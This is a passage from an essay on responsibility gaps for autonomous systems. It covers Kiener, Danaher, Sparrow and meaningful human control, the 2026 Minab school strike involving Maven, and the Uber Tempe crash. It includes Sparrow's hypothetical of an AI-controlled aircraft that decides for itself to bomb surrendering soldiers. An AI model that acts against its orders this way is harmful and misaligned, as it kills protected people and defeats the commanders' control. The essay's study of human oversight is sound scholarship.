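The lift example shows how much choice designers have. A manufacturer that cannot predict the software's behaviour can still add a fixed rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes. The system could go on learning within that limit, as Maes's Kasbah agents haggled freely above a seller's minimum price. Matthias never considers this compromise. He says only that most citizens would not want to do without learning machines, which may be true in general without being true of a particular lift that has no time limit.

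Even so, a responsibility gap still exists when people have chosen to leave it open. Matthias worried about the injustice of blaming people for what they could not control, and a norm that makes the manufacturer answer for everything might be unjust in the same way. It is also misleading to speak as if one body made the choice, since a developer who refuses to release an unpredictable agent may lose customers to a competitor who will release one. Johnson's reply is stronger against the idea that gaps are inevitable. If she is right, the accountability objection applies to particular design and deployment decisions, and someone can be asked to defend each of them.

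### Taking responsibility

In an earlier paper, *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* (2022), the philosopher Maximilian Kiener assumes for the sake of argument that some AI systems create responsibility gaps. He asks whether certain people could take responsibility for the harm just by saying that they do. David Enoch had already defended a power of this kind. Promises are a familiar case of words creating a duty, since a person who promises to help a friend move house becomes obliged to help.

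The main objection is that people do not become responsible for something just by saying they are. Someone who announces that he is responsible for last night's earthquake is mistaken. In practice, the people with most to answer for may also be the least willing to volunteer, and a company could pay a junior employee to accept responsibility in their place. Making acceptance a condition of using the agent would be safer. Technology and Society quotes two computer scientists, Mamdani and Pitt, who want the owner to take responsibility for "all possible behavior of an agent" while it acts on the owner's behalf. The owner would then have a reason to think about the agent's behaviour before letting it run.

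### Too many responsible people

In *AI and Responsibility* (2025), Kiener no longer grants that there is a gap. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Most of us would think the driver callous if he called it bad luck and said it had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an explanation and an assurance that he took care. Kiener calls this duty "strict moral answerability". People have it, even if they are not at fault, when they caused or contributed to a harm and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

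To support this, Kiener borrows the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason still applies after someone fails to act on it. A father who fails to take his children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. Likewise, a driver who tried to avoid hitting anyone and failed should do the next best thing, which includes answering to the family.

With AI, many people are in the driver's position. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol has written software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car speeds up, skids and crashes, and neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan are both answerable for the whole crash, as are any testers, regulators and interface designers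 who contributed to it. Adding more people may affect the strength of each person's duty, but it does not remove anyone's duty. Kiener excludes people who caused nothing, such as the designer of a faulty backup system that never ran.

Kiener therefore sees an abundance of responsibility. Questioning everyone responsible is impractical, but singling out a few is arbitrary and unjust. Volunteers have a smaller role here than in his earlier proposal. They were already answerable, so volunteering creates no new responsibility, but it gives others permission to question them in particular. A contract that named one party in advance would do much the same.

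Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, also denies that AI creates a new kind of moral problem. In his view, the gap comes down either to the problem of many hands or to the older question of whether groups can be responsible as groups.

Critics have two main objections to Kiener. The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that the lorry driver is not morally answerable, because the accident does not reflect his judgement. Others may say that even if strict answerability is real, it leaves nobody to blame. Kiener replies that a responsibility gap exists only where responsibility is needed as well as absent. The movements of the planets, for example, leave no gap, because nobody needs to be responsible for them. He thinks that if people reliably answered for the harm they contributed to, blame would be needed only if their answers revealed a fault.

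How far this succeeds depends on what counts as an answer. According to Kiener, a driver who is clearly blameless need only say something like "I did my best, but I failed" and add that the failure was beyond his control. This may mean a great deal to bereaved parents from the man who was driving, but much less from four hundred employees of a software company, whose lawyers could write it for them. Such an answer would also fall short of accountability in Bovens's sense.

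### Doubts that a gap exists or matters

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, John Danaher (2022) summarises the dilemma Daniel Tigard uses to reject the problem. He argues that if we can trace a machine's action back to people who are responsible for it, there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame, then nobody is, and it is a mistake to demand that somebody should be. Tigard also suggests, more controversially, that it may be appropriate to attribute some kinds of responsibility to some machines.

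The second half of the dilemma leaves out a difference between machines and earthquakes. Nobody was ever to blame for earthquakes, so it is a mistake to look for someone to blame for one. But when a machine takes over a clerk's job, people lose someone they could have blamed for the same error, and Himmelreich's definition of a gap accounts for this loss.

*Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2025) traces such disagreements to an older dispute about what makes people responsible. One side says that people must have control and knowledge to be responsible, and that others may hold them responsible only if they are. The other side follows the philosopher Peter Strawson, who argued in 1962 that our practices of holding each other responsible, with feelings such as resentment, determine who is responsible. Tigard is on Strawson's side, which allows these practices to adapt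 to new machines. Oimann and Tollon found no author on that side who believed in a responsibility gap.

Defenders of Strawson's view must explain how a practice of blame can be wrong. Toddlers would not become blameworthy if most people began to blame them, so defenders usually add that blame must be fitting. They then have to say whether it is fitting to blame an engineer for something she could not foresee, which is much the same question Matthias asked.

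Peter Königs doubts that gaps matter, and Kiener cites him as one of the few who argue that they are no problem. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, also argues that a gap need not be a problem. Blame helps to prevent harm and affirms the victim's worth, but other things can serve these purposes. If software wrongly blocks a worker's account, a programmer may be able to fix the error without anyone being punished, and if a machine kills a soldier, a funeral can honour him.

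Both substitutes are incomplete. A programmer can repair the software, but somebody must want the repair enough to pay for it, so Johnson's point about pressure on developers applies here. A funeral honours the dead without acknowledging that anyone did wrong. But if no one did wrong, there is nothing to acknowledge, and the chapter is right that the remaining loss is smaller than people imply when they talk of a gap, though it does not claim that a gap would never matter.

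### Four kinds of gap

Part of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what is missing. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four gaps, which Danaher lists:

- In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame for a harm.
- In a moral accountability gap, the people involved cannot explain to each other, or to those affected, what the system did and why.
- In a public accountability gap, officials cannot explain to citizens a decision that they made with the system's help.
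- In an active responsibility gap, the people who design or use the system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the means or the will to fulfil it.

The last gap concerns the future and the others concern what has already happened. The replies to Matthias close them to different degrees, roughly as follows:

| Reply | Culpability | Moral accountability | Public accountability | Active responsibility |
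|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | No | Only what comes out in court | Only what comes out in court | Partly, because harm costs money |
| Professional duty | Only if an engineer fell short | Partly | Only if a public body enforces it | Yes, for engineers |
| Design for human control | Partly | Yes, if people can follow the system | Yes, if officials can follow it | Yes |
| Taking responsibility | Disputed | Only if the volunteer understands the system | Only if an official volunteers | Yes, if done in advance |
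| Strict answerability | No, but Kiener denies the need | Partly | Only if a forum can demand answers | Partly |

The table omits Tigard and Königs because they deny that there is a gap to close or that it matters. Strict liability does badly in the table because none of the four gaps is about money. A European Commission report on autonomous vehicles, which Danaher also describes, adds a compensation gap, in which nobody pays for the damage. Strict liability closes that gap well, as long as the liable party can pay.

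The two accountability gaps depend heavily on whether people understand the system. Suppose a council refuses to house a family on the advice of a neural network. The council can name the officer in charge, discipline her and pay compensation, and still be unable to tell the family why it refused them.

### Gaps that might be welcome

Danaher believes that responsibility gaps exist and that people should sometimes be glad of them. He is concerned with tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and any decision leaves one unmet. A doctor may have the time and resources to save only one of two patients, one aged 80 and the other 50. Whichever she saves, and however good her reasons, she may always feel that she failed the other.

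According to Danaher, people cope with such choices in three ways. Some deny any conflict, which spares them distress but depends on ignoring the truth. Others decide and live with the consequences, which may include guilt and unfair blame from people who would have chosen differently. Others let someone else decide, but then that person suffers. Facebook's content moderators, for example, look at traumatic material so that other people do not have to. A machine can decide without suffering, but Danaher thinks this relieves people only if nobody traces the responsibility back to them.

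He limits the argument to choices that really are tragic and to systems that reliably take account of the conflicting values. He also warns that people who delegate too often may lose the capacity for moral judgement. Within these limits, he rejects the premise in the argument from abdicated judgement that people ought to weigh such decisions themselves.

One worry is that this gives companies and officials an excuse. Rubel and colleagues use the term "agency laundering" for hiding one's own part in an outcome by handing the decision to something else. Their example is Facebook, whose automated system made it easier to aim advertisements at antisemites. Facebook controlled the system and profited from the advertisements. It promised changes but denied responsibility for what had happened, citing the system's complexity. Danaher answers that nobody should be blamed for a truly tragic choice,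 so delegating one does not hide any blame. To stop people from pretending that a choice is tragic, he wants open discussion before anyone delegates it, and he suggests insurance funds for the victims of unexpected harm.

Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegation does not reduce responsibility. If hospital managers let a machine divide their budget between treatments, they are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher compares the managers with two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a disputed field. The farmers may be right to ask him, and they are not responsible for how he divides it.

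The comparison does not help the managers much. Both farmers agreed to the arbitration and can ask the arbitrator for his reasons, whereas the hospital's patients did not choose the machine and may be unable to learn why it decided as it did. Danaher says that an opaque system is sometimes preferable, because a clear statement of the trade-offs would bring back the burden of choosing. That would spare the managers distress by leaving patients without an explanation. A hospital could protect doctors from unfair blame without a machine, by publishing its rules for such cases and promising not to punish anyone who follows them. Rebecca Crootof, who reviewed the paper for Jotwell in 2022, admired it but expected to go on arguing for closing gaps, with more nuance than before.

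### Releasing a system known to be unpredictable

Matthias's conclusion depends on the inference that if nobody could predict an act, nobody is responsible for it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* tests this inference with the case of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. He could not control the car during the seizure or know when it would come, but he knew that he might have one and chose to drive. The chapter argues that he is responsible, and that people who knowingly use unpredictable machines are responsible in the same way. Oimann and Tollon report that Himmelreich makes a similar point about a military commander, who may have no control over a particular harm but does control the risk of it.

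Matthias comes close to conceding this. In a footnote, he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly warning of the dangers, but he calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. He also says it is no use knowing that 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly, because that does not guarantee that a particular lift will. But responsibility does not require a guarantee. Knowing that a seizure was fairly likely was enough to make the driver responsible, even though he did not know when he would have one.

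Whoever releases a system is responsible for releasing it even if they could not predict a particular act, but they do not necessarily deserve blame for every harm it causes. Suppose a rural clinic uses the cancer test because it has no pathologist, tells patients how often the test is wrong, and sends everyone with a positive result to a specialist. A healthy woman tests positive and spends a terrible fortnight waiting for her appointment. The clinic owes her an explanation, but it took a reasonable risk and nobody is to blame. The same is true when a good vaccine harms a few of the people who receive it, so harm without blame is not unique to autonomous systems.

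The handbook chapter accepts that there may be a gap when nobody could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. Such harms are rarer than Matthias's examples suggest. He imagines a robot dog that learns to save battery power by galloping, then runs into a child and injures him. The maker may not have foreseen the galloping, but anyone who sells a moving robot for family homes should expect it to bump into children, and could limit its speed.

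An agent that can send messages, spend money and write programs can go wrong in far more ways than a lift can, and its developer cannot list them all. Marino and Tamburrini discuss a mathematical theory that can guarantee, for some tasks, that a machine will probably learn to be approximately correct. Even with this guarantee, one of the machine's rare errors could be disastrous. A developer might therefore learn from testing how often an agent fails without learning how bad the worst failure could be.

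A developer who cannot predict what an agent will do has a reason to restrict what it can do, and if he ignores that reason, he is at fault for something within his control. He has a better excuse if he restricted the agent sensibly and tested it, but it still caused harm in a way that no one had reason to consider. In cases between these, people may have known only that something might go wrong, which supports less blame than a specific warning would.

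The comparison with the driver is also too simple, because he both knew about his illness and decided to drive. With an agent, the developer may have the test results while a shop decides what to use the agent for. The shop can then say it did not know the risk, and the developer can say it did not choose the use. A legal duty to hand over the test results would weaken both excuses, because the shop would know the risk if the developer complied, and the developer would be at fault if it did not.

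## Autonomous weapons and the demand for human control

An army has a clearer chain of accountability than a shop that buys an AI agent from another firm. Every soldier has a superior, and superiors answer for much of what their subordinates do. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow nevertheless argued that autonomous weapons would break this chain and that armies should therefore not use them.

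### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine has not mistaken them for anything else. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or that the bombing would frighten other troops. A human pilot who did this would face a charge of war crimes, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try instead. His argument runs roughly as follows:

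1. An army fights justly only if others can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. When an autonomous weapon kills wrongly, the candidates are its programmers, the commanding officer and the machine.
3. It is not fair, or not possible, to hold any of them responsible.
4. So it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow defends line 1 on two grounds. The first is that respect for enemies requires somebody to accept responsibility for killing them, and their relatives are entitled to know who decided it and why. An army that denies its enemies this respect treats them like vermin. The second is practical, since wars would become worse if nobody could identify and prosecute war criminals. Sparrow accepts that every war has accidents for which no one is responsible, but he objects to weapons that typically have this result, and thinks it is part of what is wrong with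 anti-personnel mines.

### Programmers, commander and machine

According to Sparrow, the programmers are responsible only if they were negligent. If they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army takes on the responsibility by using it. A weapon that learns may also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, whom we do not hold responsible for what their children do after leaving their care.

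This argument is similar to Matthias's about learning machines and has the same weakness, since programmers who cannot predict a weapon's behavior can still restrict it. The comparison with parents does not help much either. We stop blaming parents partly because their grown children can answer for themselves, and Sparrow denies that the weapon can. His point about warnings is sound, but it shifts responsibility to the army without removing it.

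The commanding officer is therefore the crucial candidate for responsibility. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and he is responsible for the people it kills. Sparrow admits that autonomous weapons may be similar enough to artillery if "autonomous" only means that a weapon is not always predictable. But he thinks it also means that the weapon selects its own targets, and that its orders influence what it does without determining it. Blaming the officer then becomes less fair the more the weapon really chooses for itself.

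The argument for clearing the officer of blame assumes that the weapon chooses in a strong sense, which Sparrow does not claim to explain. He calls the sense in which such a weapon "could" attack the wrong target somewhat mysterious, and he treats the weapons of 2007 as similar to other long-range weapons. A drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank because its training images were poor has not chosen to disobey anyone, so the comparison with artillery holds.

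Sparrow's reason for ruling out the machine is better. Nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer. An army could lock up a robot, destroy it or leave its gears unoiled, but this would hardly satisfy a grieving relative. If engineers built a machine that suffered as people do, it would count as a person, and sending it to the front would defeat the purpose of using robots, which was to keep our own soldiers from dying.

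Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child soldier is too independent for his commander to control fully, but he understands too little to deserve punishment. Sparrow concludes that nobody is responsible when such children kill civilians. However, international law makes it a war crime to recruit a child under 15, so a commander can be held responsible for putting the child on the battlefield even if nobody is fully responsible for each shot. An officer who deploys a weapon he cannot control is in much the same position.

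Marcus Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the accountability problem can be solved by looking at the whole chain of command, because people at different levels share responsibility. This makes it less important to find one culprit, but brings back the problem of many hands. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* (2024) describes each of the many people and decisions behind a use of force as a point where accountability can work or fail.

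### What a commander controls

Johannes Himmelreich accepts for the sake of argument that responsibility requires control, but argues that the commander has enough of it. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if she can give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and the outcome would not happen without the order.

Suppose she orders a drone to patrol a large region, out of radio contact, and attack legitimate targets. She does not control whether it bombs a particular lorry, because in a slightly different situation the same order would have led it to bomb another lorry or nothing. But she controls whether it might bomb something, since without her order it would stay on the ground.

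Himmelreich points out that three claims cannot all be true:

- The commander did not control this bombing.
- Responsibility requires control.
- The commander is responsible for this bombing.

Other philosophers reject one of the first two claims. Himmelreich rejects the last and says that, strictly, she is responsible for taking the risk. To show that this responsibility is still serious, he imagines a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two captives at random. Nobody would excuse the killer because he did not control which captive died. In a gentler example, the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, and both the climber and a ranger die. The team's head may have done nothing wrong, but she has to answer for the decision to attempt the rescue.

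This refutes line 3 of Sparrow's argument as long as "responsible" means answerable. It doesn't show that the commander deserves blame, which Himmelreich says depends on whether she was negligent or reckless. It also gives the relatives less than Sparrow wanted for them. They want to know why their son died, and the commander can only explain why she took a risk that someone would die. But the family of a man killed by a stray shell gets the same answer, and few people think this makes artillery unjust.

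### Accepting blame in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept almost all of Sparrow's argument, including that neither the programmers nor the machine can be held responsible. They propose that a person of high rank, such as a president or a general, sign a "blank check" before the weapons go into action. As a condition of holding office, that person would accept blame and punishment, as well as any praise, for whatever the weapons do. A ship's captain already accepts blame for her officers' actions, even when nothing she did led to them.

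Champagne and Tonkens admit that blaming a commander who has signed for an autonomous weapon resembles scapegoating, but they think her informed consent makes it fair. They also expect the need for a signature to make commanders careful, since no sensible general would sign for a weapon she had not tested. In their view, the weapons should not be deployed if nobody is willing to sign. They suggest asking serving officers whether they would, because the answers might be enough to stop development.

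Consent makes it fairer to penalize someone, but it can't make her deserve blame for what she could not have prevented. If a general tested a weapon thoroughly and it still killed prisoners, the relatives would know whom to punish, but they would be punishing her only for having signed a form. If she signed without testing the weapon, she was reckless, and the signature adds little to her guilt.

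The proposal works better as a way of securing accountability. It names one person before anything goes wrong and sets a consequence for that person, which answers two of the four questions in the refund case. Its weak point is enforcement, because a president who has signed may still control the army that would investigate and the prosecutors who would bring the charge. Champagne and Tonkens assume the punishment will follow but do not say who would carry it out.

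### Would fewer war crimes answer Sparrow?

According to Champagne in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, the American roboticist Ronald Arkin countered Sparrow by saying that robots could be more moral than people. A machine does not take revenge for a dead friend or shoot because it is afraid, so it might break the laws of war less often than soldiers do.

Suppose that soldiers would unlawfully kill a hundred civilians and autonomous weapons would kill ten. Arkin has then given a strong reason to use the weapons, but he has not said who is responsible for those ten deaths. Sparrow's line 1 is a condition that every just army must meet, and an army cannot meet it by killing fewer people, so Arkin does not answer Sparrow on this point.

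But Sparrow also defended line 1 on practical grounds, arguing that armies would behave worse without prosecutions. If the weapons reliably behaved better than soldiers whom courts can prosecute, that defence would be much weaker, and line 1 would have to rest on respect alone. Filler (2026) adds in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that a commander who refuses to use AI where it could reasonably reduce civilian harm may have dirty hands too.

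Whether the weapons would behave better is an empirical question, but comparing robots with soldiers may be the wrong way to answer it. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller has made a claim like Arkin's, that such weapons could be more accurate because they do not depend on human ability. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) replies that many states bring AI into their armed forces mainly by teaming people with machines. The relevant comparison is then between soldiers with and without the software, including the mistakes people make because they trust it.

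Arkin also designed a "responsibility advisor" that would show a commander what she is taking responsibility for before she deploys a weapon, and would record the reasons for using lethal force. Champagne and Tonkens say this misses Sparrow's point because it restricts the robot's freedom, and Sparrow was writing about robots that are really free. They read Sparrow correctly, but an army deciding what to buy can choose the restricted weapon.

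Sparrow later added an argument that does not depend on responsibility. In *Robots and Respect*, he argues that sending a machine to kill people fails to show them the respect due even to enemies. A 2016 response, also titled *Robots and Respect*, finds no real difference in this respect between autonomous weapons and accepted ones. A cruise missile, for example, does not seem to show its targets any more respect than an autonomous weapon does.

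### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and campaigners have mostly asked for "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The phrase became popular before anyone had defined it well enough to guide an engineer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, drawing on philosophical work about when people are in control of their own actions. They propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

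Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to destroy a warehouse where the enemy stores rockets. She wants the warehouse destroyed only if no civilians are inside. That night, several families with children are sheltering there.

The tracking condition requires the drone to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that matter for them. The drone must detect whether there are children in the warehouse and hold its fire if there are, and it must do this reliably when circumstances change. A drone whose software had learned from its training pictures to treat dark buildings as empty would not meet this condition. It might spare a hundred lit houses and then bomb families in their homes during a power cut. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a real program with this kind of flaw, which seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but relied on the snow in the background of most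 wolf pictures.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who helped to design or use the drone to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly blame him or her for those effects. Suppose the programmers know that the drone cannot detect people in the dark, but think that its use is the army's business. The commander knows that she will have to answer for the strike, but she was poorly trained and believes that the drone can detect everyone. Nobody has both kinds of understanding, so there is a responsibility gap.

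The remedy in this example is better training and a clear warning, which any army could provide. But the condition is hard for real commanders to meet. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists six things a general must consider before using such a weapon. They include whether it can operate lawfully in that place, whether enemies could take over its software, and whether her staff could switch it off at once.

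Having a person approve each attack does not ensure meaningful control, because that person may press the button by reflex when a light comes on. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, such approval may also be unnecessary if the drone tracks the right reasons and its destination was chosen by a commander who understands it. Critics such as Peter Asaro disagree and want a person to decide on every attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with these critics that the robots of 2018 could not meet the tracking condition on an ordinary battlefield.

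Control in this sense doesn't guarantee good conduct. A commander who uses a crude drone to massacre civilians has meaningful control over it, since it does what she wants and she understands what she is doing. This result makes sense, because a court would know whom to convict.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a United Nations fact-finding mission attributed it to an American airstrike with two cruise missiles, reported 157 deaths (123 of them children), and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.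 The article also mentions a UN communication citing information that at least 168 people had died.

American forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps staff find and list targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, published by Newsweek in November 2026, reports that the system helped the forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

Most of what the public knows about Maven's part in the Minab strike comes from anonymous officials. EconoTimes summarises an investigation by Bloomberg, whose sources took part in the military's internal review. They said that military records still labelled the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted these recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not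 assess the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but according to The Next Web, he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a person made the final decision, but that is his own assessment.

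The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March and interviewed service members who took part, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, members of Congress demanded the results (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). Representative Jason Crow asked again in October. That month, Bloomberg reported that senior officials meant to withhold the report until after the November elections. Newsweek found that the Pentagon had not released it by 26 November.

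### A final decision at great speed

If the press accounts are right, Maven recommended targets and people approved them, so it was not an autonomous agent in the sense used here. Minab is therefore a test of the most common remedy for autonomy, which is to leave the final decision to a person.

Sparrow had doubted this remedy in 2007. He described a fighter pilot whose computer shows other aircraft as icons marked friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision on whether to fire, but if an icon is wrong, it is unclear how far he is responsible for the result. An officer who sees a school on a list of Revolutionary Guard sites is in a similar position, unless he has the time and the means to check.

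Striking 1,000 targets in 24 hours works out to about one every 86 seconds. Many people presumably worked on them at once, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on the school. But Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. A commander can use the time saved to check each target more carefully or to attack more targets. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites a Ukrainian drone developer who sees in Minab a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

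On Bloomberg's account, the process failed the tracking condition. The commanders presumably did not want to bomb a school, but the list relied on an old record and did not change when the building's use changed. Old records can also mislead officers who work with paper maps, so machine autonomy did not cause the error. The software may have made the error easier to miss by putting the site on a list that people trusted and by leaving less time for someone to check a recent photograph.

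It is also too early to say that nobody is responsible. Himmelreich's reasoning applies even better to a fast campaign than to a single drone. Whoever set the pace, and whoever decided to do without the civilian-harm specialists, could have foreseen and controlled the risk that some targets would be wrong. They may deserve more blame than the officer who approved this target. Amodei's and Petraeus's statements that a human decides do not settle who is responsible, because they leave out what that person knew and how much time he or she had.

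The clearest failure so far is one of accountability in Bovens's sense. DeCamp (2026), in *Report: Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, cites Bloomberg's finding that Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, and adds that the administration had still not admitted responsibility in mid-October. The armed forces could identify and question the people involved, but Congress asked for an explanation and did not get one. The administration could have stayed silent after a fully manual strike too, and a better weapon would not have prevented that.

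The companies' position is more closely tied to the technology. A developer that doesn't know whether a customer used its model in a strike cannot explain the model's part in that strike. Palantir's denial may be true, but outsiders cannot check it without the inquiry's findings or the system's records. An army that wants human approval to be a real check could record what each approver saw, how old the information was and how long the approval took. It could also require a named officer to confirm from a recent image what a building is used for. That would slow the campaign, and it would let investigators question an officer who had a real chance to stop the strike.

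### The weapons talks

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that by November 2015, nine states had called for a preemptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, and that the International Committee of the Red Cross saw broad agreement that people should keep control over a weapon's critical functions.

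The convention's members have since given the work to a group of governmental experts. In November 2023 they gave the group a mandate to formulate "elements of an instrument" and report to a review conference in 2026, but they did not settle whether the instrument will be a binding treaty. The group must decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text that nearly all the others want. In the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, 166 states voted in December 2024 for a resolution calling for further consultations on these weapons, and three voted against.

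Even a strict treaty might not cover a case like Minab. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use a common definition of autonomous weapons as robots that select and attack targets after launch without further human intervention. Maven made its recommendations before launch, and people approved them. To protect the school, a rule would have had to govern how armies check the targets that software proposes, whatever weapon they then fire.

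## Self-driving cars with and without a human supervisor

Unlike the officers who approved targets in the war on Iran, who could in principle have taken longer over each one, the supervisor of a self-driving test car has only a second or two to act. She has to watch a machine that nearly always drives well and take over when it doesn't. In March 2018 a supervisor in Tempe, Arizona, failed to do this, and the car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The taxi company Waymo now carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. If accountability depends on having a supervisor, it should be harder to hold someone responsible for a crash by one of Waymo's cars than for the one in Tempe.

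### The last six seconds in Tempe

Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software was driving a test route at about 44 mph. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any pedestrian crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

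| Seconds before impact | What the software registered | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | By turns a vehicle and an unknown object, either still or moving along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | A bicycle, at first still, then moving along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
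| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | One-second delay before any braking |
| 0.2 | The same | Audible alert and a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The same | The driver turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a marked crossing, although the company trained its safety drivers for that situation using motorised dummies on a closed course.

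Three decisions about braking made things worse:

- Uber switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank commands from both.
- Uber made its software wait one second after detecting an emergency, in case of a false alarm. The driver could take over during that second, but the software did not alert her.
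- If hard braking could no longer prevent a crash, the software did not brake hard just to make the crash less severe.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies so that its self-driving system and Volvo's braking system could run together, which suggests that Uber could have kept Volvo's system on from the start.

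The safety driver's phone streamed a television show for the whole trip. She looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down for the last time six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the test system's tablet, but its records showed that she had not.

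The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as a contributing factor. Uber's self-driving division had no safety plan or dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Every car had a camera facing the driver, but managers rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked hers. The board also criticised Arizona's weak oversight of testing and noted that Herzberg had taken methamphetamine, which may have impaired her judgement.

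### Who faced consequences

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks, and neither side disclosed the terms. Arizona's governor suspended the company's testing in the state eight days after the crash. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The following year a grand jury charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

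The NTSB's findings about Uber carried no penalty. The board does not assign blame, and American law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Shneiderman had used the board as his model for investigating failures of autonomous systems, and its investigation of the Tempe crash explained the failure thoroughly. But Bovens's definition of accountability requires the power to impose consequences, and the board could only recommend changes.

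### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term for a human operator who protects a machine's reputation by taking the blame for a failure they had little control over.

Her main aviation example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. His colleague tried to correct this, but neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The plane's angle then became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the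 water less than five minutes after the sensors froze.

American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion and gave less attention to the sensors, although Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them on planes of that model. The pilots did make a basic error, but Elish points out that the two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated planes and had little practice flying by hand.

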